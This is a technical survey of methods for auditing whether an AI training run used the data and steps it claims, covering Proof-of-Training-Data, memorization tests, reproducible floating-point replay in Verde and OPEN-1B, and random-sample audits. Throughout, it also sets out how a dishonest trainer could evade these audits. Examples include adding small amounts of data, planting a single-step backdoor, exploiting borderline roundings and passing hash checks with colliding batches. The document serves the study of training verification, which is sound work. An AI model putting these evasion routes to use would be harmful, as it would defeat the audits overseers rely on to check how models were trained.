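Choi and colleagues proposed a way to commit a trainer to every batch of a run before the first step. The trainer derives the data order and the model's initial weights from a hash of the whole dataset. The auditor can use a low-compute statistical test to check whether each checkpoint shows signs of the data the trainer claims to have used just before it.

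They call the problem Proof-of-Training-Data. It narrows an earlier proposal by one of the three, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), in which governments check large training runs using weight snapshots that the chips save at random times. For each snapshot, the trainer must report the data, recipe and checkpoints that led to it. Shavit counts a report as false if either the data or the hyperparameters differ substantially from those actually used, while Choi and colleagues consider only false data.

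### The definition

Definition 1 writes out the completeness and soundness conditions from the first section, with the same error rates δ₁ and δ₂. Let D\* be the true dataset in its true order, M\* the true recipe, and W\* the final weights. As before, 𝒯 is the trainer's protocol and 𝒜 the auditor's. An honest trainer computes (W\*, J\*) = 𝒯(D\*, M\*, c₁), where J\* is the supporting evidence and c₁ is unavoidable hardware noise. In the two conditions, an output of 1 from 𝒜 means acceptance and 0 means rejection:

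- For an honest report, Pr[𝒜(D\*, M\*, J\*, W\*, c₂) = 1] ≥ 1 − δ₁.
- For every computationally feasible adversary ℬ who produces a false report (D, M, J) = ℬ(D\*, M\*, J\*, W\*, c₃) with D ≠ D\*, Pr[𝒜(D, M, J, W\*) = 0] ≥ 1 − δ₂.

c₂ is the auditor's own randomness, such as the choice of examples to test, and c₃ is the adversary's. The probabilities are over the random choices and the noise, not over adversaries, so a protocol fails the definition if it always misses one kind of false report, even if it catches nearly every other kind.

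The condition D ≠ D\* is very strict, because a single altered example makes a report false. Choi and colleagues concede that an auditor who does much less work than the trainer will almost certainly miss a difference of a few examples, so their protocol doesn't meet Definition 1. They call it a toolkit of heuristics and focus on reports that are false about a substantial fraction of the data.

The evidence J is the series of checkpoints. With evidence of this kind, a protocol needs two properties:

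- Uniqueness, the condition from the first section: the trainer cannot find a second dataset and recipe that would honestly lead to W\*, even with a lot of time.
- Faithfulness: if the reported checkpoints could not have come from training on the reported data, the auditor can detect this.

Replay tests only faithfulness, since every step of a valid second history would replay correctly.

### Deriving the seed from the data

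To make a second history hard to find, Choi and colleagues restrict which training runs are acceptable. The trainer computes a random seed s from the examples d₁ to d_a:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

H is a public cryptographic hash function, and ∘ joins values end to end. The last term, s_rand, is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks freely, which lets them run several experiments on the same data. The procedure is as follows.

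1. The trainer hashes every example, joins the hashes and s_rand, and hashes the result to get s.
2. A public generator turns s into the initial weights W(0).
3. Another public generator turns s into a random order for the examples.
4. The trainer sets aside the last examples in this order as a validation set and trains on the rest in sequence.
5. The auditor later repeats the calculation and checks that it gives the reported initial weights and order.

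The auditor needs only the hashes for this. If the hashes are arranged in a tree, the trainer can reveal individual examples on request, and the auditor can check that each one belongs to the dataset.

Changing one bit of one example changes that example's hash, which changes the input to the outer hash and therefore s. The new order has no relation to the old one. If a run has 18 checkpoints, and so 18 segments, each example has a 1 in 18 chance of landing in the same segment as before. A trainer who alters a single character in the reported dataset would therefore have to claim the wrong segment for about 94% of the examples, and the initial weights wouldn't match either.

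This also defeats the edited training logs that Thudi et al. and Kong et al. described. If an owner removes a record from the log after training, the dataset changes and the recorded order no longer follows from it.

### Why the claimed batch cannot be fitted to the state

In the one-weight network from the first section, the examples (2, 1) and (1, −1) produce the same update only when w = 1. A trainer who used (2, 1) and wants to claim (1, −1) has to know that the weight is 1 before choosing the false example. Attacks that construct artificial data to push the weights in a chosen direction also require knowing the current weights before choosing the data.

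This is circular because the seed depends on the reported dataset, which includes the false example. The seed determines the initial weights and the data order, which in turn determine the weights at the step in question. If the trainer picks an example to suit the current weights, adding it to the dataset changes the weights that the prescribed run will reach at that step. The trainer can try another example, but has to train up to that step again to find out the new weights.

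The commitment constrains only what the trainer can claim. A trainer can commit to a harmless dataset, use the correct seed, data order and initial weights, and still train on other data at some steps. Choi and colleagues treat such cases as problems of faithfulness, which the auditor has to detect with replay or statistical tests.

### Assumptions and excluded cases

The argument treats H as a random oracle, an idealized function that returns an independent random value for each new input. Under that assumption, the only way to find two datasets with similar orders is to guess and check. No real function is a random oracle, and Choi and colleagues leave it to others to find a better-founded substitute.

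Guessing values of s_rand to get a chosen order is also hard only for large datasets. Twelve examples have about 479 million possible orders, fewer than the 4.3 billion possible values of s_rand, so a trainer could probably find almost any order they wanted. A hundred examples have about 10¹⁵⁸ orders.

Another assumption is that nobody can construct data that produce a chosen gradient at almost any weights the run might reach. Choi and colleagues know of no way to do this. But near-duplicates cause a similar problem on a small scale. Two almost identical texts usually have almost identical gradients whatever the weights, so a trainer could commit to one and train on the other without knowing the weights in advance.

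The trainer must also be unable to find a seed whose initial weights happen to lead to W\*. Choi and colleagues give an informal argument based on symmetry. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's behaviour, and a layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings. Training from reordered initial weights gives the same final weights, reordered in the same way. The usual random initializations favour no ordering, so all these versions of the final weights are equally likely. If k versions are all more than 2r apart, at most one can be within r of W\*, so a random seed has at most a 1 in k chance of leading to weights within r of W\*.

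The argument fails if the versions are close together. In a linear model with a strongly convex loss, every starting point leads to roughly the same final weights, so the choice of initial weights provides no protection. Choi and colleagues do not establish exactly which conditions rule out such cases.

Finally, the trainer must have all the data before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data by acting and receiving rewards, so the trainer has no complete dataset to hash beforehand. The same problem affects online learning, where data arrive during the run, and methods that train several models together. If data arrive in large blocks, the trainer can compute a new seed for each block and continue from the current weights. Shavit had suggested that the chip log a hash of the planned batches and hyperparameters before training, but did not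 see how to extend this to online reinforcement learning.

### Letting public randomness choose the batches

*zkUnlearner* applies a similar idea to machine unlearning. After a request to delete a record, the trainer must retrain without it and prove that they did. A dishonest trainer might look for a batch without the record whose gradient is within ε of the gradient of some batch that contains it. Training on the first batch would be allowed but would preserve the record's influence.

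Using public randomness to assign examples to batches leaves the trainer far fewer batches to search. With 256 examples, one of them deleted, and batches of 10, there are about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ possible batches without the deleted record. With public randomness, the number of candidates per epoch is |D|/b, rounded up (Lemma 1), where |D| is the size of the dataset and b is the batch size. That gives 26 candidates in this example.

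The random numbers come from a verifiable random function. The trainer uses a secret key to compute a number that looks random and a proof that anyone can check with the matching public key. The trainer can't choose the number but learns it before anyone else. It therefore has to commit to the dataset first, or it could arrange the examples to suit the numbers.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that this "tremendously" reduces the chance of forgery. If each candidate batch independently has a probability p of matching a forbidden one, the chance of at least one match among N candidates is

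1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, a match is practically certain among 2.7 × 10¹⁷ candidates but has only a 0.0026% chance among 26. If p is 0.1, however, the chance among 26 is about 94%. The theorem compares the two situations without giving a value for p, which depends on the model, the data and the tolerance. *zkUnlearner* leaves that question to future research.

Near-duplicates of the deleted record also remain a problem, because a batch that contains one may match no matter how the examples were assigned. The framework has the trainer prove, for every example in the batch, whether its gradient is within a set distance of the deleted record's. This flags suspicious examples, but it's still unclear what to do about them, because they may belong to someone who never asked for a deletion.

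### The memorization test

An auditor still has to find out whether the trainer followed the committed order. Choi and colleagues use the fact that a language model does slightly better on text it has just seen. They measure this for an example d at weights W as

ℳ(d, W) = (average loss on the validation set at W) − (loss on d at W)

Subtracting from the validation loss removes the general improvement that training brings. The test mostly uses the change in this quantity over segment i:

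Δℳ(d, i) = ℳ(d, W_i) − ℳ(d, W_{i−1})

where W_i is the checkpoint at the end of the segment. For example, suppose the average validation loss falls from 3.30 to 3.28 during a segment while the loss on d falls from 3.30 to 3.18. Then ℳ rises from 0 to 0.10, so Δℳ is 0.10. An example from another segment would typically show a smaller change. After its own segment, an example's ℳ gradually declines as the model forgets.

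To test the order, the auditor estimates the median of Δℳ over the whole training set, then samples examples from the segment and counts how many lie above that median. If the claimed order is no better than a random one, each example has a 50% chance of lying above it, and the probability that at least 70 out of 100 do is about 0.00004.

That would be strong evidence in most settings, but a trainer can try billions of values of s_rand and report the one that fits best. The auditor should therefore combine the segments. With 100 examples from each of 18 segments, the probability of at least 60% falling above the median by chance is about 10⁻¹⁷, assuming the examples are independent. Even a trainer who tried every value of s_rand would be very unlikely to find one that gave this result by chance.

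A related calculation estimates an upper limit on the share of a segment that the trainer skipped. The auditor finds the 10th percentile of Δℳ among the validation examples, then counts how many of the segment's claimed examples fall below it. Examples the trainer used should rarely fall below it, but about 10% of skipped examples should, because they should behave like validation examples. The auditor divides the fraction of claimed examples below the percentile by 10% to get the estimated limit, λ.

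Suppose only 1% of the examples actually used fall below the value. If the trainer used the whole segment, λ is 0.1, and the auditor can infer that at most about 10% of the segment is missing. If the trainer skipped half, the fraction is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%, and λ rises to 0.55. The auditor can use a high λ to choose which segments to replay, but it doesn't prove that data are missing, because the model may have memorized little.

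The seed also determines which examples go into the validation set, so the trainer cannot fill the set with unusually hard or easy text to influence the comparison.

### The GPT-2 experiments

Choi and colleagues tested all this on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They trained it on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, for 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each, or about 8.8 billion tokens, which was just under one epoch. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

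On average, ℳ was highest at the checkpoint immediately after an example's segment. The pattern disappeared when a random order replaced the true one, and it persisted in a two-epoch run. In Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published the exact data order, the effect was clearer in larger models and weaker late in training, when the learning rate is small. For the 70-million-parameter version, λ was not a tight limit even on honest data. For the 1-billion-parameter version, λ was about 0.05 even with 5,000 steps between checkpoints.

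They then simulated four kinds of false report.

| False report | What the trainer did | Memorization tests | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined runs | Switched to a different run after the ninth checkpoint | Detected: memory of earlier segments stops at the join | The weights jump at the join |
| Interpolated checkpoints | Trained to the fifth checkpoint, then averaged its weights with the final weights in varying proportions | Detected | The validation loss can look normal |
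| Omitted data | Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data | Detected | Replay can confirm it |
| Added data | Added 50% more web text, or 5% more data in the form of code, to one segment | Not detected | The weights move unusually far, and replay gives different weights |

The memorization tests cannot detect added data because the auditor doesn't know which extra examples to test, and the model has still learned from the declared ones. Replay detects it if the auditor picks a segment where data was added. If the additions are spread over much of the run, a few randomly chosen segments should include at least one such segment. If they are large and concentrated in a few segments, unusual movement of the weights reveals them. Modest additions in a few segments can escape both checks.

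With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests use 1.3% as much computation as training. The auditor needs four loss calculations per sampled example: two for the segment's own examples (before and after the segment), one for examples from the whole training set, and one for validation examples. Each takes about a third as much computation as a training update, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%. This excludes replay, which would add 5.6% for each of the 18 segments repeated.

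### Statistical evidence from memorization

Memorization is a contested form of evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, consider a data owner who wants to convince a third party that a model was trained on their work. The owner has to show that a membership inference test would rarely flag a model trained without that work. Checking this requires retraining the model without the work, which nobody can do efficiently for a large model, so the test's false-positive rate remains unknown.

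An auditor under Proof-of-Training-Data has an advantage over this data owner. The seed randomizes both the order of the examples and the choice of validation set, so the auditor has a basis for comparison without retraining. The auditor loses this advantage if the trainer secretly trains on the validation examples too.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) similarly uses a random training order to test whether one model derives from another. Models tend to memorize later training examples better, so the test checks whether a suspect model assigns higher probabilities to examples that came later in the original run. If the original developer shuffled the data at random, one can calculate the exact probability that an independent model would show this pattern. The experiments covered more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12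 billion parameters, and this probability was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases.

This extends the evidence for order-dependent memorization to larger models and to cases where auditors can only query the model. It is evidence that a model came from a particular run, but it would not reveal undeclared data in that run.

### Small additions and single steps

Choi and colleagues say that their protocol cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors, since both may involve only small additions of data. It also misses small direct changes to the weights. They warn that a trainer might mask larger changes by misreporting hyperparameters such as the learning rate, or by combining several kinds of false report.

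The memorization test is too coarse to check a claim about a single step. One batch is 0.1% of a 1,000-step segment, while the smallest omission in the GPT-2 experiments was 5%. The test also can't detect the order in which the trainer used the batches within a segment. Yet Seddik and colleagues showed that one step can be enough to plant a backdoor. The auditor can use the committed order to identify the batch for a given step, but can only test whether the trainer used it by replaying training from a checkpoint near that step.

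Liu and Sharma record every training step to detect small additions to the data. For each step, the trainer's system commits to the batch and to the state before and after the step. It then replays about 1% of the steps, chosen at random only after they are recorded. In their tests, this reliably detected added data, but the memorization method did not. They also record a compressed projection of each weight matrix, which reveals a direct change to the weights unless the change leaves the projection intact.

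The reliability figures apply to attacks that affect many steps. At a 1% replay rate, the system has a 95% chance of replaying at least one of 300 independent false steps, but only a 1% chance of replaying a single false step. The approach also depends on a recording program on the trainer's machine that the trainer cannot forge or modify, and on a rule that an abandoned run counts as a failed audit. Without that rule, a trainer could restart until the random selection missed every false step.

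## Exact repetition of a step on different hardware

If the trainer and the auditor get the same result to the last bit, the auditor can compare a hash of the replayed state with the trainer's hash and doesn't need a tolerance. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long whatever the size of the model, so a trainer can easily publish one for every step. Changing one bit of one weight changes the hash, which helps most with substitutions that measuring distance could not catch, such as replacing a single low-loss example in bfloat16.

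Comparing hashes also does not show how far apart two states are, so an honest trainer whose state has one wrong bit fails in the same way as a trainer who used different data. The method works only if honest executions match exactly, including on different types of GPU, where a framework's deterministic mode is not enough to ensure a match.

### Following the trainer's rounding

One solution is to calculate with extra digits and then round them off. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer computes each layer's output in 64 bits and rounds it to 32 bits before passing it on, in both the forward and backward pass. Differences between GPUs start in the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding removes nearly all of these differences. Rounding fails when the results on two GPUs fall on opposite sides of a rounding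 boundary, the midpoint between two neighbouring 32-bit numbers.

An example from the paper shows the problem with rounding 32-bit sums to 16 bits. The trainer and the auditor both add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2, but in different orders. The 16-bit numbers nearest the sum are 23.375 and 23.390625, and their midpoint is 23.3828125.

| | Trainer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 10.02 + 13.1628… + 0.2 | 10.02 + 0.2 + 13.1628… |
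| 32-bit sum | 23.3828144 | 23.3828125 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 23.390625 | 23.375 |

The auditor's sum is exactly at the midpoint, so the usual rule for ties rounds it down. Rounding increases the difference from 0.0000019 to 0.0156, a factor of 8,192.

To prevent this, the trainer logs rounding directions as "up", "down" or "ignore". Here the entry is "up", but the auditor has rounded down. After reading the log, the auditor changes the result to 23.390625, the next 16-bit number above the sum, which matches the trainer's value.

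Copying the trainer's rounding direction every time would sometimes give the auditor the wrong result. Suppose the trainer gets 23.390624 and the auditor gets 23.390626. Both round to 23.390625, the trainer by rounding up and the auditor by rounding down. If the auditor followed an "up" entry, it would wrongly round to 23.40625. The trainer therefore logs a direction only if its result is further than a set threshold from the number it rounds to, and otherwise logs "ignore".

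Srivastava and colleagues chose the thresholds by measuring how much each kind of layer's outputs differed between pairs of GPUs. With these thresholds, the trainer logs a direction for about 39% of the outputs of a convolution (the main operation in image networks), but only 0.2% of those of a normalization layer, assuming values fall evenly between neighbouring 32-bit numbers. The thresholds are based on measurements and are not proven limits, so an honest trainer could fail the audit on a GPU with larger differences.

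In tests on every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs (the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti), the auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly throughout both training tasks. Rounding without a log did not keep the weights identical.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 23 million | 117 million |
| Task | Training from scratch on CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning on Shakespeare |
| Log per step, one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
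| Log per step, packed and compressed | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Time per step without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Time per step for the trainer | 28 s | 11 s |
| Time per step for the auditor | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Corrections by the auditor per step | about 25 | about 21 |

The times come from an unoptimized prototype. They may also leave out the extra time needed for 64-bit arithmetic, since the paper describes the baseline only as training without rounding or disk access.

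Storage is the main limitation. The log for ResNet-50 takes up about as much space as a 32-bit copy of all its weights. Unlike the weights, the log also grows with batch size. The GPT-2 batches held only 512 tokens. With the same amount of log data per token, a step of 4.7 million tokens, as in OPEN-1B, would produce a log of about 180 GB even for a model as small as GPT-2.

Nearly all of this storage is unnecessary, because only about 25 of the 456 million entries per ResNet-50 step made any difference. When Srivastava and colleagues rounded more coarsely, discarding five more bits, the auditor needed no corrections at all. Coarser rounding had little effect on the models' performance but slowed training. It makes values near a boundary rarer, but they can still occur.

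The log also gives the trainer some influence over the auditor's result. Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer who knows the auditor's GPU and picks the most convenient combination of borderline roundings. They argue that the trainer could not plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, because the data and hyperparameters still have to be correct. Differences between GPUs moved the final weights by an average distance of 1.1, compared with 133.2 for a change in the order of the data.

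Their correction rule, as printed, leaves a wider gap because it requires the auditor to follow a logged direction even when the auditor's own value is far from a boundary. An auditor could close the gap by rejecting such entries, and could treat a step that needs thousands of corrections as suspicious.

### Searching for the first disagreement

If honest results always match, two parties with different results can find out who is wrong without repeating the whole run in front of a judge. Srivastava and colleagues adapt a "verification game" that Teutsch and Reitwießner designed for blockchains. Each side arranges the hashes of its checkpoints in a Merkle tree, in which every parent is the hash of its children, so the hash at the top commits to every checkpoint. The two sides then compare hashes from the top of the tree down until they find the first checkpoint where they differ.

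*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) continues the search inside the training step, down to a single operation. Most of its authors work at Gensyn, a company that wants to build a worldwide market for computing power and needs a way to check the work of suppliers it has no reason to trust.

In Verde, a client gives the same job to two trainers and accepts the result if their final hashes match. Otherwise a referee, who may be the client, looks for the first step where the trainers diverged. The trainers send the hashes of a few evenly spaced checkpoints, and the referee picks the first interval that starts with equal hashes and ends with different ones. Both trainers rerun that interval, saving more closely spaced checkpoints, and the process continues until the interval is a single step.

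OPEN-1B's run had 80,957 steps. If each round divides the interval into 20 parts, the interval shrinks to about 4,048 steps, then 203, then 11, then 1, so the referee finds the step in four rounds, compared with 17 if each round halved the interval. The trainers repeat about 5% of the run during the search. Dividing the interval into 100 parts would take three rounds and reduce the repeated share to about 1%, but each trainer would have to store 100 checkpoints, which take up several terabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters.

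The second search covers the operations within the disputed step, such as matrix multiplications, including those of the backward pass and the optimizer. For each operation, both trainers record what it is, which other operations it is connected to, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The hash of the whole step is the top of a Merkle tree built from these records. A trainer therefore cannot give one account of the step in the first search and a different one in the second. The referee looks at the first record on which the trainers differ:

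- If the operation or its connections differ, the referee checks them against the model that the client specified.
- If an input differs, it must come from the starting state or from an earlier operation. The trainers agree on both, so the referee can look up the correct hash.
- If only the output differs, the referee recomputes that operation.

The same procedure catches a trainer who substitutes another batch. If the trainer records the substituted batch, their record differs from the other trainer's where the data enter the computation, and the referee can compare both records with the client's data. If the trainer records the agreed batch but computes with another, the first error appears in the output of the first operation on the data, and the referee finds it by recomputing that operation.

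According to Arun and colleagues, recomputing a single operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. A large matrix multiplication can be split further if the referee's machine is very limited. *Verde*, Gensyn's announcement of the system, suggests that the referee could be a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. That remains future work because Ethereum, the blockchain Arun and colleagues have in mind, has no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

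The guarantee requires at least one honest trainer. The referee is then certain to accept that trainer's result. If both trainers submit the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. If they submit different false results, the referee exposes one of them and accepts the other. Arun and colleagues therefore want trainers who are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, as they might if they rented the same data centre.

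Two full runs also take at least twice as much compute as one. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes a variant in which the second party repeats only one randomly chosen interval between checkpoints, and a large penalty is supposed to deter the trainer from cheating. This avoids most of the second run, but the client no longer has a complete honest run to compare with, so a false step in any other interval goes undetected.

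### Reproducible operators

Instead of using rounding logs, Verde has its trainers and referee run RepOps ("reproducible operators"), a library that carries out floating-point operations in the same order on every supported device. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products. RepOps computes many entries at the same time but adds the terms of each sum one after another. This leaves some of a GPU's parallel processors idle, especially when the matrices are small.

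In the 2025 tests, training a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters took 67% longer with RepOps on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. At that time RepOps worked only with 32-bit numbers and a single GPU on each side. Srivastava and colleagues reported a smaller slowdown for their method, but RepOps needs no log and does not depend on thresholds. Arun and colleagues wrongly cite the other method's log of 18 MB per step as the figure for a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, when the model had 117 million.

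Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, extended it to a cluster of 48 GPUs for OPEN-1B and to audits on ordinary processors and Apple GPUs. This required several conventions besides the order of addition.

Hardware can compute a × b + c in one instruction that rounds once, or in two instructions that each round. With two significant digits, 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6 gives 0.09 if rounded once, but 0.1 if the product 1.69 is first rounded to 1.7. Compilers for different devices make different choices, so RepOps always uses two instructions.

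Floating-point formats use subnormal numbers to fill the gap between zero and the smallest normal number. Apple GPUs replace them with zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default. RepOps replaces them with zero everywhere.

The same seed can produce different random numbers on different devices. Srivastava and colleagues found that five types of NVIDIA GPU produced the same numbers only when a program requested at most 40,960 at a time. RepOps uses a counter-based generator, which calculates the number at position i directly from the seed and i, so the result doesn't depend on how a GPU divides up the work.

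To average six numbers, CPUs divide their sum by 6, whereas NVIDIA's software multiplies it by a rounded value of 1/6, so the results can differ in the last bit. RepOps multiplies on every device.

Conventional data-loading software changes the order of the examples when the number of GPUs changes. OPEN-1B's training text is a single numbered sequence of 4,097-token windows, and this sequence depends only on the seed and the list of source files. With R GPUs, GPU number r takes the windows whose number leaves a remainder of r when divided by R. Changing the number of GPUs therefore changes which GPU processes a window, but not which windows belong to the step.

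### Auditing one step of OPEN-1B

For most of the run, OPEN-1B's 48 GPUs were spread over six machines with eight GPUs each, and every GPU processed six small groups of four text windows per step. An auditor with a single device repeats all of this in sequence:

1. Load a published checkpoint, which includes the optimizer memory and the position in the data.
2. Reconstruct the 1,152 windows of the next step from the seed and the source files.
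3. Play the part of GPU 0 by computing the gradients for its six groups and averaging them. Then do the same for GPUs 1 to 47.
4. Add the results of the eight GPUs in each machine in ascending order, and average them.
5. Combine the six machines in the same pairs as the cluster did: 0 with 1, 2 with 3, those two sums with each other, 4 with 5, and finally the two remaining sums. Average the total.
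6. Apply the optimizer, hash the new state, and compare the hash with the published one.

Step 5 combines each pair of partial sums as soon as both are ready and moves unpaired sums to disk, so the auditor's device never has to hold six full gradients in memory at once.

The auditor computes the whole gradient, so clipping doesn't cause the problems it causes when an auditor checks only the last layers. The auditor also has to follow the recipe's special rules. OPEN-1B skipped five updates whenever the length of the gradient exceeded 5. This happened twice, at steps 1,782 and 43,737, and an auditor who missed the rule would reject an honest trainer's run.

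The published checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so to check a step between two of them, an auditor has to replay the run from the earlier checkpoint. The auditor can also check each replayed step against a hash of its batches, weights, optimizer memory and gradients. The first mismatch identifies the step where the replay and the original run diverged.

### The cost of exactness

Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with an optimized PyTorch version of the same model. All speeds are in thousands of tokens per second on the full cluster.

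| Version | Speed | PyTorch's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, bfloat16 | 1,136 | – |
| RepOps, bfloat16 | 129.1 | 8.8 times |
| RepOps, mostly 8-bit integers | 217.5 | 5.2 times |
| The same, with a hash at every step | 169.4 | 6.7 times |

They estimate that reproducible training takes about five times as long as training with PyTorch, but this leaves out the hashes and compares 8-bit with 16-bit arithmetic. The last row is the actual run, which took 27.8 days of active training. At PyTorch's speed, the same 400 billion tokens would have taken about four days. These figures are much worse than the 67% from 2025, probably because the earlier tests used 32-bit arithmetic on both sides and so did not compare RepOps with the faster formats that most trainers now use.

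The 8-bit format suits exact repetition because integers add up to the same total in any order, so the sums inside a matrix multiplication need no fixed sequence. But it made the model slightly worse, with a loss about 0.2 higher than the PyTorch version's after 400 billion tokens. The slow software also limited how much text Gensyn could train on. OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size trained on ten times as many tokens, averages 31.9 on the paper's benchmarks, compared with 25.4 for OPEN-1B.

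Hashing takes about 6 seconds per step, or 21% of the time on the full cluster. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of this time by computing the hashes on the GPUs instead of first copying the state to the main processor.

### Replay time and coverage

Donaghy and colleagues do not report how long one device takes to replay a step, but their speed measurements allow a rough estimate. Eight H100 GPUs in one machine processed 42,100 tokens per second without hashing. If one H100 is an eighth as fast, it would take about 15 minutes to replay a step of 4,718,592 tokens, about 25 hours to replay an interval of 100 steps, and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run. A laptop or consumer graphics card would take much longer.

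Many people can divide the intervals among themselves, since each one starts from a published checkpoint. About 810 auditors with one H100 each could cover the run in roughly two days, allowing for the larger batches near the end. Donaghy and colleagues propose this kind of shared audit but do not report how much of the run anyone has audited. They did compare hashes when engineering problems forced them to restart the run several times from earlier checkpoints. Those comparisons show that the cluster could repeat its own work, but they are not an independent audit.

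They also write that the run ends in a single hash that "definitively proves" the model was trained as declared. The hash fixes Gensyn's claim so that nobody can change it later. Only replay can show that the claim is true, and only for the steps replayed.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A different batch still passes the check if it leads to exactly the same state as the claimed one. Rounding makes this more likely in OPEN-1B, which stores weights in bfloat16 without the usual 32-bit copy. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.000045, the learning rate at the end of the run, leaves a weight of that size unchanged.

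The hashes remove most of this problem because they also cover the gradients and the optimizer's running averages, which OPEN-1B stores as 32-bit numbers. Donaghy and colleagues do not discuss exact collisions, and nobody has proved that none exist for a model like OPEN-1B. The seed for the data order is 42, whereas Proof-of-Training-Data derives the seed from the data. Changing a document after the run would therefore leave the rest of the order intact, and the auditor would notice the change only by replaying the step that used the document.

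Auditors also depend on the trainer's software. Gensyn released the training code and a program for audits, but Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary. If RepOps contained an error or a hidden function that changed the update identically on every device, the trainer and auditors would all get the same wrong result, and every hash would match. A second library, written independently to the same conventions, would reveal the problem.

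Harmful data in the declared dataset would also pass this audit, as it would any replay audit. OPEN-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents, and two thirds of its tokens come from a single collection of web pages. Gensyn relied largely on the original publishers' quality filters.

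## Auditing a random sample of steps: four protocols of 2026

Replaying all of OPEN-1B would take a single H100 about 2.4 years, so an auditor working alone can check only a sample of steps. The sample size needed depends almost entirely on the share of steps that are false.

### How many steps to draw

Suppose a run has N steps and m of them are false, so the false share is s = m/N. The auditor draws k different steps at random and replays them. Assume for now that replay always exposes a false step. The first draw misses with probability 1 − s. A miss removes an honest step from the pool, which slightly raises the false share of the remaining steps, so the next draw misses with a probability just below 1 − s. The same holds for every later draw, and therefore

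P(all k draws miss) ≤ (1 − s)^k

For a 95% chance of detection, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s), which is roughly 3/s when s is small.

| False share of steps | Draws for 95% detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The formula does not include the length of the run, so if 1% of the steps are false, 299 draws are enough whether the run has 10,000 steps or 10 million.

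Sampling works badly when false steps are rare. If 0.01% of the 80,957 steps in OPEN-1B's run are false, there are eight false steps, and an auditor sampling without replacement needs about 25,300 draws, or 31% of the run, for a 95% chance of drawing at least one. If only one step is false, the chance of drawing it equals the share of the run sampled. The auditor would have to replay 95% of the run for a 95% chance of finding it, and 299 draws would give a 0.4% chance. This hard case matters to an auditor who fears a backdoor, because Seddik and colleagues planted a backdoor in a single step.

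All these figures hold only if replay always exposes a false step. If it does so only half the time, the auditor needs about twice as many draws.

### Why the trainer has to commit first

The bound assumes that the trainer fixed every record before learning which steps the auditor would draw. A trainer who knows the sample before training can cheat on all the other steps, and one who learns it later, but before handing over the records, can redo the selected steps honestly. The auditor therefore waits until the trainer has committed to the records, then draws the sample using randomness that did not exist earlier, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain or the next value from a public beacon, a service that issues random numbers on a schedule.

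Revealing the draws sooner lets the trainer store less. In SciCheck, by Nguyen and colleagues, the trainer commits to one epoch's checkpoints at a time, learns which parts of that epoch the auditor wants, and deletes the rest. This reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But the total number of draws is fixed, so after the last one the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues point out this weakness and suggest selecting each part independently with some probability p. The trainer then can't use earlier draws to predict later ones, and the auditor misses all m false parts with probability (1 − p)^m.

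### Segments of 50 steps

Nguyen and colleagues built SciCheck for scientists who want to certify a training run to their peers. The trainer posts a full specification of the run to a tamper-evident ledger, trains, and commits to the training state at the start of every 50-step segment and the weights at its end. The auditor replays k segments and computes for each

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where w is the committed starting point, w′ the committed end, and ŵ the end of the replay. Every e must be below a tolerance. To set it, the auditor trains a reference model, replays segments of that run, and multiplies the largest error by ten.

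The experiments used three small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters: a classifier for particle-physics data, a classifier for photos of cats and dogs, and a network that compresses and reconstructs handwritten digits. In the fabricated runs, a forger trained for only part of the run and committed the last genuine checkpoint for every skipped step. The committed weights don't change across a skipped segment, so w′ = w and e is exactly 1. The highest tolerance in the experiments was 0.84, so any fully skipped segment fails if the auditor draws it. The table compares the bound for k = 10 with the results from 45 runs per network at each severity.

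| Share of run fabricated | Bound on runs that pass | Measured, lowest and highest network |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31% to 49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2% to 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% comes from the cat-and-dog classifier, for which 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of those 22, none of the ten draws landed on a fabricated segment. With 83 segments in a run, the exact probability that all ten draws miss is 30%, so we would expect 13 or 14 such runs. If the draws were independent, 21 or more would occur about 1.4% of the time. Bad luck seems a likely explanation, since the study tested nine combinations of network and severity, and a result this unusual could have appeared in any of them.

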